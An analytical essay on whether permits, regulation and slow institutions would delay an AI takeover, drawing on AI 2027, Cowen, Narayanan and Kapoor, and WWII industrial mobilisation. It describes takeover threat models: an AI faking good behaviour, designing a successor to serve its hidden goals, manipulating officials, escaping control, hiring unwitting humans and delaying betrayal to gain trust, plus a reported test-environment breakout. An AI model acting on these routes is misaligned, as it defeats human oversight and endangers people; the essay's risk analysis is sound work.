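# Whether slow human politics and bureaucracy would hold back a rapid AI takeover

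## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether slow human institutions would protect people from an AI system that tried to take control of the world. The argument that they would is that governments take years to approve a factory, so an AI cannot take over in months. The journalist Timothy B. Lee draws on years of reporting on robots to make a version of this argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Lee points out that the driverless-car company Waymo has working cars but still needs years to expand, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

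The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader claim that regulation already puts strong speed limits on AI in high-stakes work, and they predict that AI will keep spreading slowly there. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes this passage and disputes it, citing a social network that released an untested update of its built-in chatbot to the public. The chatbot then spent hours posting abuse. This is decent evidence that the speed limits have gaps, but it isn't evidence that a chip factory could skip its permits.

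Two other replies matter more. The first is that governments have moved very fast when they badly wanted to, above all in wartime mobilisation, when a whole economy is redirected to one urgent purpose. The second is that slowness also hampers the defence, since institutions that need years to approve a factory may need years to agree to shut down a dangerous AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, makes the wartime comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, and also expects that a fast enough transition would leave no time for safety legislation. The two replies are in some tension, because an emergency that speeds up a government can also speed up its response to the AI, so much depends on which emergency the government thinks it is in.

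### What a takeover is

An AI takeover happens when an AI system, or several acting together, gains power over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls nearly the same endpoint "permanent human disempowerment", in which people may stay alive and even prosper but lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way of restoring it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason an AI system would attempt a takeover. A system whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world it fully controls, and it could fake good behaviour until it has the means to take over.

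A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and outside their control. This is a much lower bar than a takeover. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, 2026) recounts how, in September 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and reached another organisation's live systems. That was rogue behaviour, but nowhere near a takeover. A dominant AI system has decisive influence over a state or an economy. It need not be rogue, since people may have given it that influence willingly. Its dominance becomes a takeover only when people can no longer reverse it.

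Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length range from minutes, hours or days, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "fast takeoff", to several decades. Takeoff and takeover can take different amounts of time, but the factory argument tends to blur the two. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post describes a takeoff of about a year that happens mostly in software, as AI systems find better methods for building AI systems. By the end, there is a data centre full of superintelligences, but the rest of the world has hardly changed. Factory permits would have done little to slow that takeoff, though they might matter afterwards.

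The last term is self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems could maintain and expand their own hardware, power and industry without humans. Cotra proposed it as a forecasting milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would meet it if their population could keep growing even after every human suddenly died. If they killed everyone before reaching that point, they would not survive either. But Cotra thinks they could plausibly take over earlier and keep power while people still did key physical jobs, perhaps because the AI had manipulated or coerced them.

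This matters for Lee's argument, which is strictly about self-sufficiency. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency arriving within 20 years at under 10 per cent, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. Yet Lee also grants that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people, if enough humans were willing to wear cameras and earpieces and do as it told them. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and that they would not put up with it. This part of the argument depends on whether humans would consent, and no longer on construction times.

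Takeovers also differ in how visible they are. People can see an open takeover happening. In a hidden one, the AI system prepares in secret, or under an innocent description, until resistance is useless. The final move can still be abrupt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the army defected even though Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent only six months earlier. A covert plot of that kind gives few signs in advance, and a short final phase leaves little time to prepare once they appear.

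It also matters whether the AI system takes power by force or is given it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), people may hand decisions to AI because it cuts costs and wins market share, or humans and AI may come into conflict over resources such as energy and raw materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a military example in which an army that removed its AI would be outmatched by one that kept it, so the AI gains power without seizing it. Rosenbacke thinks control is usually given away "one delegation at a time". Slow institutions offer less protection against this than against force, because the people who would have to object are the ones approving the handover.

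### The permission brake and the response chain

Institutional friction is delay caused by permits, reviews, votes, courts, negotiation and chains of command. Asking whom a given delay slows down is more useful than treating friction as a single quantity, as people on both sides of the dispute more or less do.

Friction slows an AI system when its plan includes steps that need human consent or cooperation, an effect called the permission brake. A planning office that is slow to process an application for a power plant delays the plant even if nobody in the office suspects what it is for. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) offers some support for the brake from a simulation in which agents gain capability by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is better at picking which hypothesis to test, but a given test takes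 every agent the same time. In the version that represents digital work, with no approvals required, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When Luuk added a wait for authorisation to ten of the hundred real hypotheses, the advantage fell to 2.8 times.

A fixed delay reduces an AI's speed advantage over people. Suppose a project takes people 90 weeks and an AI 10 weeks because the AI wastes less effort. Greater intelligence cannot shorten the wait for approval, so if both must also wait 60 weeks for it, the totals become 150 and 70 weeks. The AI is then about twice as fast as people instead of nine times as fast.

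Luuk's agents, however, cannot get around the queue by forging the signature, persuading the official to hurry or choosing a plan that needs no signature. The simulation therefore measures how much the queue slows an AI that has to wait in it, but not how often an AI would have to wait. Luuk also thinks the protection is weaker in purely digital domains, where trial and error is fast.

Where humans have to stop an AI system, friction slows the humans. Stopping a rogue AI takes four stages, which together make up the response chain, and an outbreak of food poisoning has the same ones:

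- **Detect.** Someone notices that something is wrong: a doctor sees five patients with the same symptoms in one evening.
- **Attribute.** Investigators work out who or what caused it: they trace the illness to a batch of oysters.
- **Decide.** Someone with the authority to act chooses what to do: the food agency orders a recall.
- **Carry out.** People make the order real: shop staff take the oysters off the shelves.

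Published plans for AI emergencies divide the response into slightly different stages. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use detection, escalation and containment, while Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists detection, verification, response and recovery. Attribution and decision are worth keeping as separate stages because they fail for different reasons. Investigators may lack evidence, and a cabinet with enough evidence may still disagree about what to do. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials might have to decide whether an incident counts as an emergency while it is happening.

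The chain only works if it finishes in time. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a traditional industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas an AI failure or attack could spread through connected networks in minutes. Many of the institutions that could slow a takeover could also slow the response to it, as when a court that can hold up a factory for a year also holds up a shutdown order.

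### Why a slow controller loses control

Modelling oversight as a control loop helps explain why a slow overseer might be unable to control a fast system, and suggests when it still could. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats an organisation and its technology as such a loop. A controller, such as the staff of a company running an AI service, tries to keep a process within safe limits. The controller learns what the process is doing through sensors and sends commands to it through actuators. In the method's terms, accidents happen when the loop no longer keeps the process within those limits.

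A command can cause danger in four ways: the controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when it is not needed, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues single out timing and duration as especially hard to get right when an AI is much faster than the humans. If information arrives faster than a person can respond to it, the controller has to predict what the system will do next, and predictions about a complex and very fast AI are likely to fail. An order to shut down one data centre might be right when someone drafts it in the morning but useless by the afternoon, because the system has copied itself to another. If the AI is also working against the controller, possibly without the controller's knowledge, whichever side can observe, decide and act faster has the advantage.

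Barrett and colleagues draw this point from Anthony Aguirre's essay *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it*, which compares the human overseer to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. For each day the executive experiences, the staff experience seven weeks.

The comparison proves less than it seems to. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers have used the same method on organisations in which one chief executive oversees thousands of people who collectively know far more, and that layers of management make this workable. They add that speed may be a real difference between humans and AI, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. People also control things much faster than themselves by using circuit breakers, which are emergency stops that someone authorised beforehand and that need no new decision when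 triggered. Gruetzemacher's examples are automatic trading halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors.

Barrett and colleagues modelled a simple loop with a human operator. They left regulators and higher management out of scope, and say it is an open question whether the method applies to superintelligence. Extending their argument to a state is therefore an inference, but it seems a fairly safe one, since ministries and courts add steps to the loop and rarely remove any.

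### What would count as constraining a takeover

People who say that bureaucracy would "constrain" an AI may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is prevention, meaning that every workable takeover plan has a step that needs human consent, humans refuse it, and the AI cannot get around the refusal. A weaker claim is that bureaucracy would delay the takeover long enough for people to stop it. The weakest is mere delay, meaning that the takeover would still happen, but later. The remark about factory approvals, taken alone, supports only mere delay, though people often treat it as if it proved prevention.

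A takeover attempt that is stopped in time may still do severe damage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises a scale on which the mildest incidents are easy to contain, more serious ones do severe damage and are difficult but not impossible to contain, and the worst are permanent. A delay succeeds if it keeps an incident from becoming permanent, even if the damage is severe.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on protecting nuclear material assumes that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier, so the purpose of a fence is to give the guards time. The guidance adds that delay helps the response only after the first detection, a condition the debate about AI often misses.

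Suppose an AI's plan would take six months unhindered, but permits stretch it to eighteen. Suppose too that once people notice the plan, they need three months to find the source, decide and act. If they notice in month fourteen, they finish in month seventeen, with a month to spare. If they notice in month sixteen, they finish a month too late, and the permits have delayed the plan by a year without stopping it. Slow institutions can also delay the response. If it takes five months instead of three, even noticing in month fourteen is too late.

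Unlike a fence, bureaucrats can ask questions, which gives them an advantage as an obstacle. An inspector who has to approve a factory may want to know what it is for, and could detect the plan as a result.

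## Where an AI takeover would need human permission

How much the need for human permission protects people from an AI takeover depends on what the AI system needs and how much of that someone has to approve. The argument that permission would slow a takeover is strongest if the AI must become self-sufficient. To do without humans, it would need a working industrial economy, and almost every part of one has an owner, a neighbour or a regulator who could object.

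### What self-sufficiency takes, and who has to agree

Chips are probably the hardest thing for an AI to obtain without human permission. A new chip plant needs building and environmental permits, and its most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, which needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. *AI 2027* assumes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there only at the end of 2024, even with federal subsidies.

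A new power station also has to wait while the grid operator studies its effect on the network. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 took nearly five years from applying for a connection to starting commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Big electricity consumers have to queue too. In July 2026, large projects in New York alone were seeking connections for a combined 12 gigawatts or more, about the output of a dozen big nuclear reactors, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

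A data centre needs the local authority's consent to use the land, and sometimes the state's as well. Construction commonly takes another year or two. But Elon Musk's company xAI says it fitted out its first data centre, in a disused factory in Memphis, in 122 days. It ran gas turbines there for months before the county issued a permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. Permits delay a builder much less when it can start work without them and argue about them later.

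Acquiring factories and robots would involve fewer officials, because an AI could buy existing plants. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. Buying one of these car companies would require shareholder approval and a merger review, whose first stage in the United States normally lasts 30 days. Robots that stay inside a private plant need few permits of their own.

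Buying instead of building would save an AI the most time on raw materials. S&P Global put the average time from discovering a mineral deposit in the United States to producing from it at about 29 years. An AI could skip nearly all of that by ordering copper from a trader, who has no reason to ask what it is for. This works until the AI's industry needs more than the world's existing mines can supply. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy has to find its own materials and energy only once it is as large as the human economy.

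Until robots are good enough to replace them, the AI also needs human workers. Each worker can refuse, but employers usually get their consent by offering a wage, and hiring takes weeks.

The consents on the list come either from sellers, who usually agree quickly and want only money, or from officials, who take longer and may refuse. An AI in a hurry would buy what it could and apply for the rest in parallel, for example by filing for a power station and a chip plant on the same day. Its total delay would then be the longest single wait it couldn't avoid, not the sum of all the waits. If it buys its metal and generates its own power, the longest wait is probably for the chip plant, at three years or more. This is a real obstacle to a takeover in months, though a much smaller one than a 29-year wait for a mine.

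### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the broadest argument that human institutions will slow AI down. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that government consumption is about 18 per cent of the American economy, healthcare almost 20 and education 6 or 7, which together with the non-profit sector comes to roughly half. He expects these sectors to use AI badly, and thinks better organisations would take something like 30 years to replace them.

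Economists call this mechanism cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper and wages rise everywhere, including in industries that have not improved. The slow industries then take up a growing share of spending, and the growth of the whole economy depends more on them. Patel objects that AI could supply a thousand times more workers to every barbershop as well as to Google. Cowen replies that cost disease is one case of a more general pattern, in which abundant intelligence makes whatever else is scarce matter more and each further increase in intelligence worth less. His example is clean water, which much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks even though there is no shortage of the intelligence needed to supply it.

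In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen argues that regulation, energy and public opposition would slow AI's effects. If AI multiplied the number of good ideas for drugs by ten, those ideas would still have to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. New energy supply would also be slow, since even the encouraging developments in nuclear power may not produce any electricity for ten years or more. Cowen also expects a "massive fight" with people who accept that AI has benefits but brought up their children for a different kind of world, and he does not predict who would win.

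Cowen thinks most economists underrate AI. He forecasts that it will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which over 30 to 40 years would make the economy roughly a sixth to a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been. A drug that used to take 20 years to develop might take ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by following a technology from the laboratory into use. *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: a new method, a product built on it, early adoption by individuals, and the changes in organisations and laws that let people use it fully. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the whole process takes decades. Their 2025 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives air traffic control as an example of the last stage going wrong, because it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by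 the delay.

The guide also explains that better AI would not remove these limits, since they lie outside the AI system. Even an AI that redesigned itself would face them. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

### Which of these limits would bind a hostile AI

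Much of this argument concerns economic growth and has little to do with takeover. Growth is an average over everything people buy, so slow sectors such as hospitals drag it down. A takeover needs only some parts of the economy. An AI trying to acquire chips, power and robots would not be held back by universities that take a decade to change their curriculum, and it wouldn't need FDA approval for anything. Cost disease, on which Cowen's forecast relies heavily, would hardly affect it.

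Cowen's more general point does apply to an AI takeover. A million brilliant digital engineers would still need a site and a power supply. The energy bottleneck would constrain a hostile AI that wanted to expand. Public opposition would too, at least while the expansion was visible and depended on permits.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. They add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital needs years to change how it works before it can benefit from a new AI tool, but someone who wants to break into its computers can use the same tool the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about people who misuse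 AI, but the point seems to apply equally to an AI acting for itself.

Their safety case rests on other claims. Against misuse, they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover. They argue that people can keep control of an AI that might act against its owners, even without giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Someone who rejects these claims cannot rely on slow adoption for protection against an attack.

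The guide seems to go too far in saying that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not while they develop it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in September 2026 were still under evaluation.

A narrower version of the bottleneck argument still has substantial force. Institutions would do little to slow an attack, but they could slow the construction of an industrial base. An AI that attacked before it had one would depend on the people it was attacking.

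### The reply in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, accepts that an AI would need a great deal of human permission to take over, and in its darker ending the AI gets that permission.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most of its research during 2027. That autumn, researchers find signs that the current system, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

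By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but humans could probably still "pull the plug", so Agent-5 works through the existing political system instead. It advises senior officials, does them favours and mostly follows the rules. In 2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons and promises better ones within months, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then set up special economic zones, where they waive most ordinary regulations to speed up building and production. Displaced workers take very highly paid jobs in the zones, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. In 2029 the two countries agree to merge their AIs into a single successor, which inherits the hostile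 aims of both. In 2030 the successor expands, with people's permission, into the areas where they live, and then kills them.

The scenario's narrator calls December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The takeover is then more or less complete, and no one has yet set up a special economic zone. Humans might have prevented it earlier, in the committee's vote and in the decisions to give Agent-5 more autonomy. Planning law would therefore come too late to stop this AI.

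An inspector's questions would not have helped much either, because a hostile AI and a patriotic government may want the same building for different reasons. An inspector who asked what a robot factory was for would have received the true answer that it made equipment for the military and more factories.

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander and the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, respond to Cowen in conversation with Patel. Alexander describes Cowen's view as a country of geniuses staying in its data centre and producing clever theories that never reach the economy. He expects otherwise because China would have superintelligence at about the same time as the United States. Officials in Beijing and Washington would each conclude that whichever country put it to work sooner would gain a large lead, so both would put it to work.

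The Astral Codex Ten post illustrates this by supposing that full automation gives a country growth of 50 per cent a year, and half-hearted automation 25 per cent. After three years, the first economy would be nearly three-quarters larger than a rival that started at the same size. Alexander calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide". If officials believed those figures, it is hard to imagine them waiting for an environmental review. But they would have to believe them in advance, and no country has ever had this kind of growth.

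Alexander concedes that without the rivalry, the geniuses would "sit in their data center until somebody agrees to let them out". This means that the need for human permission would hold AI back in a world without an arms race, and that his dispute with Cowen is mostly about how governments would behave under pressure.

Kokotajlo's own estimate also assumes human permission. Kokotajlo asks Patel how long an army of superintelligences would need to reach self-sufficiency, assuming that the president is keen to deploy them to beat China and "the political stuff is all set up". Kokotajlo's answer of about a year is therefore an estimate of how fast the building could go once permission had been given. Alexander puts the chance of events moving as fast as the scenario at only about 20 per cent.

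Some of Cowen's bottlenecks remain even in *AI 2027*. New medicines pass through the FDA faster than ever, but the pace is still "excruciatingly slow". The governments waive the rules that hinder the arms race and leave others in place. The waived rules are the ones a hostile AI would need waived, because becoming self-sufficient takes much the same factories as a military build-up.

### What a special economic zone would and would not remove

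A zone where most regulation is suspended replaces hundreds of small permissions with one large one. This suits an AI with allies at the top of government who can grant it. But one large request is also more conspicuous. Suspending most regulation across a stretch of desert would attract reporters and lawsuits, whereas a county planning board may not notice that it is approving one piece of a national project.

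Alexander admits that zones have limits. The first robots would probably come from existing car factories, which are in ordinary cities and employ local people. For this stage, the post suggests small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit, with larger ones on empty land later. Zones also remove only the delay of getting permission, so power lines would still have to be built and workers trained. Alexander told Patel that American wartime planners got around the workforce problem by building workers' housing at the same time as the bomber plant.

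### Would governments really waive the rules?

Events in the United States since 2025 give some support to each side. The federal government has acted roughly as Alexander predicted. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order telling agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to open federal land to them. The Department of Energy then named four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Competition with China and companies' desire to build were enough to prompt these steps, without any request from a superintelligence.

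Many states and towns, by contrast, have resisted data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter, the same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment had been halted.

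These numbers probably overstate how much computing power the opposition has prevented. The first two count delays as well as refusals, and a developer who loses in one county can often apply in the next. Moving elsewhere is getting harder, though. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before anyone has proposed a particular project.

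State lawmakers also filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums across 14 states. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on new facilities above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after legislators refused the exemption she wanted for one redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres.

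New York went further on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. It stops those above 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials write rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Some lawmakers want more, and as of 2 December a bill with stringent rules was on its way to Hochul's desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

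Alexander's reply tends to treat "the government" as one actor, which is a problem in these cases. Kokotajlo told Patel that the scenario's government means the executive branch, above all the White House, with Congress and the courts left out. But a president has little direct say over how a county zones its land. Candidates in several states have blamed election defeats on their support for data centres, so local politicians have a strong reason to resist new ones even if Washington wants them.

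However, this opposition has not yet faced a serious national emergency. People in New York were objecting to electricity bills, water use and pollution. A county may well refuse a data centre in 2026, but it is less likely to be able to keep refusing after the president announces that China is months from an unbeatable weapon. The federal government could also get around many of these objections by building on federal land, which is more or less how a special economic zone in the desert would work.

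Kapoor and Narayanan oppose emergency powers over AI, but in their Knight Institute essay they explain why a government might resort to them. They say that decades of accumulating veto points have weakened the American government's ability to carry out ordinary policy, so unilateral executive action looks like the only way to get anything done. If that is right, bureaucratic friction partly undermines itself, because the slower normal procedures become, the more tempting it is to bypass them.

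Executives can also use that speed to block projects. Hochul's moratorium stopped a whole class of projects across the state by executive order, while the Maine legislature's version failed after months of politics.

All this evidence comes from the United States, but half of Alexander's argument is about what China would do. The evidence suggests that an American government in an arms race would waive many of its own rules but struggle to waive everyone else's as quickly, though this difficulty would shrink as the perceived danger grew.

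### Persuasion

An AI might also get permission by being persuasive. Alexander argues that charisma is a skill like any other and that the most charismatic human is unlikely to have reached its limit. If the limit were just above the most charming people alive, many people would cluster near it. Instead, a few rare talents sit far out on a bell curve, which suggests that the highest level reached so far depends on how many people have been born. This is a fair reason to expect AI to become more charismatic than Bill Clinton, but a weaker reason to expect the extra charm to win over a voter who doesn't want a substation near their home.

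Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Despite their apparent disagreement with Alexander, this prediction could be correct without ruling out the plot of *AI 2027*, because a takeover might not require that kind of persuasion. An official might approve a factory for the jobs and tax revenue, and a general might accept new weapons because they are better than the old ones. Each decision can benefit the person who makes it, even though the decisions together give away control.

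AI 2027 makes a similar point, saying that its story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be true of the White House, but it looks doubtful as a claim about permission in general after 2026, when some of the world's richest companies lost one local fight after another despite having plenty of typical corporate lobbyists. To win those fights, Agent-5 would have to be much better at politics than those lobbyists, or get someone in Washington to overrule the county.

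### Routes to power that need little permission

An AI could gain power in some ways that need no official approval. A software takeoff needs no new buildings, only the continued consent of whoever runs the data centre. If the AI escaped their control, it could break into other computers, or earn or steal money online and pay people to run errands whose purpose they didn't know. It could threaten to attack infrastructure or use a biological weapon. Or it could give officials such good advice that they stopped deciding for themselves.

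None of these gives the AI an industrial base. It could clearly cause damage without one, but to hold on to power it would still need people to maintain its computers. Kokotajlo told Patel that it would not want a war with people while it still depended on them. Openly seizing power before becoming self-sufficient would therefore be a gamble that people could not organise a shutdown, or would be too frightened to try.

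The quieter routes are less risky for the AI. If it rules through willing officials, it can use the industrial base that humans already have. Lee doubted that people would tolerate taking orders from an AI, but most people in *AI 2027* don't feel that they are doing so. They have a government and well-paid jobs, and they receive the AI's instructions as they would an employer's. Permits would offer little protection here, because the AI could leave the factories with their present owners and wait.

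While an AI waits for permits, a rival system might overtake it, its developers might retrain it, or someone might find evidence against it. The longer it waits, the longer it runs these risks, which is probably the best argument that needing human permission would hold back a takeover. In *AI 2027*, however, the delay helps the AI. The final system puts off its betrayal for an unusually long time to be sure of winning, and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble.

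## How fast governments converted industry in wartime

People who expect governments to clear the way for AI often point to the Second World War. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites Willow Run, a Michigan factory where he says Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the American government first asked for one. He credits near-unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical.

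The United States government moved far faster than usual in wartime. But it was slow to start, and factories took years to reach full output even after most of the political resistance had gone.

### Two years of half-measures

When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, the US War Department had been planning for industrial mobilisation for nearly two decades. It planned for a single powerful agency to direct the economy once the country declared war. Wanek (2026) points out in *Arsenal in Transition* that the plans did not provide for large-scale mobilisation in peacetime. President Roosevelt rejected the final version in 1939 because he was unwilling to hand the economy to such an agency or to accept the political damage of imposing wartime controls in peacetime. Many Americans wanted to stay out of a European war, and Congress did not lift its ban on selling arms to the warring countries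 until November, after a bitter debate.

Foreign customers paid for much of the early expansion. British and French orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, estimates that this money made American aircraft production peak up to a year earlier.

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. The industry could then make 15,000 at most. Congress soon cut the profit that manufacturers could earn on aircraft contracts from 12 per cent to 8, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of 16 or more, because a short emergency would leave them with buildings nobody needed. In August, seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed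 contracts for only 33. Congress gave way in October. The dispute lasted all summer, although it was almost entirely about the terms of rearmament rather than whether to rearm.

Carmakers were harder to persuade. The United States had built more than 60 per cent of the world's cars in 1938, and by 1940 the companies had their best sales since 1929. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the government's production effort, had to rely on persuasion because his agencies had little power to compel companies. In June 1940 he asked Henry Ford to build aircraft engines, but Ford refused because some of them would go to Britain. Ford's refusal did little harm because another carmaker, Packard, could do the work, and Knudsen gave it the job.

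The larger problem was that no carmaker would convert its factories while its rivals kept selling cars, so the government built new factories for them instead. By October 1941, according to Wanek, the carmakers planned to do 62 per cent of their military work in new government-funded plants.

The companies also insisted that most of their equipment was unsuitable. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using the industry's spare capacity to build 500 fighters a day. The carmakers replied that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, could make munitions. By June 1942 about 66 per cent were doing war work. Reuther's plan had faults, since the air force needed bombers more than fighters and a 1940 design would soon have been obsolete. But the companies' estimate was too low by a factor of at least four. Industry estimates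 of how quickly factories could convert today may be similarly pessimistic, because the people who know the factories best may also have the most to lose from saying that conversion would be fast.

In April 1941 Knudsen proposed that carmakers build 20 per cent fewer cars from August. The companies agreed, partly because the cut was relative to a record year. They spent the months before August stockpiling steel and building more cars than ever. A rival agency then announced a 50 per cent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff, and after much argument the government settled on about 43 per cent. Wanek traces some of the steel shortages of 1942 to this delay. In November 1942 manufacturers failed to finish more than 10,000 tanks on time because they lacked steel tracks.

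### After Pearl Harbor

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft. Over the next few weeks, Congress gave Roosevelt broad emergency powers that the government had lacked, and in January 1942 he set up the War Production Board, which could restrict civilian production and allocate scarce materials. The government had spent the previous 20 months, since shortly before the fall of France, trying to negotiate the car industry's conversion to military work. At its first meeting, the board told carmakers to stop making passenger cars once they had met their January quotas. By July, an estimated 95 per cent of the industry was on military work.

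The board still had to work out how to use its powers. Its first system for sharing out materials required manufacturers to apply every quarter, which proved too cumbersome. In 1943 it began allotting fixed quantities of key materials to the army and navy, which divided them among their contractors. The armed services kept control of their own purchasing throughout. The board grew to more than 20,000 staff but could not manage the whole effort, and in May 1943 Roosevelt created another office to coordinate it.

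Output still rose enormously. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940, about 4,050 in 1941, nearly 25,000 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Their annual output of military airframes, measured by weight, grew more than fortyfold between 1940 and 1944. They built 296,429 aircraft from July 1940 to July 1945.

The conversion was less sudden than these figures suggest. Production in the first year of the war relied on factories that had expanded in 1940 and 1941, and most new factories reached full operation only in 1943. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a new aircraft assembly plant took 31 months on average from the start of construction to full operation, including 18 months to produce its first acceptable aircraft. A new engine plant took 23 months. Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long, because making the special machinery took as much time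 as constructing a new building.

Judging by these averages, if the government had started its assembly plants in September 1939 and built them at the same pace, they would have been in full operation by about April 1942, perhaps a year earlier than most of them were. Political hesitation therefore added roughly a year to the two and a half or so that building, tooling and learning took.

Hacker (2025) writes in *Arsenal of Democracy* that munitions output took more than two and a half years to peak, although the dates he gives, June 1940 and autumn 1943, are over three years apart. Planners between the wars had expected it to take 18 months. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, Knudsen expected to need 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak production, which was much closer to the actual time.

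### Willow Run, step by step

Knudsen asked the carmakers for help with bombers on 15 October 1940. At that point he wanted them to make parts for aircraft companies to assemble elsewhere. According to Quigley's account for the Warfare History Network, the army had settled on the four-engined B-24 by December, when its designer, Consolidated Aircraft, had completed only seven.

In January 1941 Henry Ford and his production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated's bomber factory in California and judged its methods 35 years behind the car industry's. Sorensen worked overnight in a hotel room on an alternative, according to Sherman in the Belleville Area Independent. He forecast that a $200 million factory with 100,000 workers could raise output from one bomber a day to one an hour.

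Ford got a contract in March, and by the end of the month 300 men were clearing the woodlot where the plant would stand. Ground-breaking followed in April, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In May, Roosevelt accepted a target of 500 heavy bombers a month, so the planned factory roughly tripled in size. Ford would now make complete aircraft as well as kits of parts.

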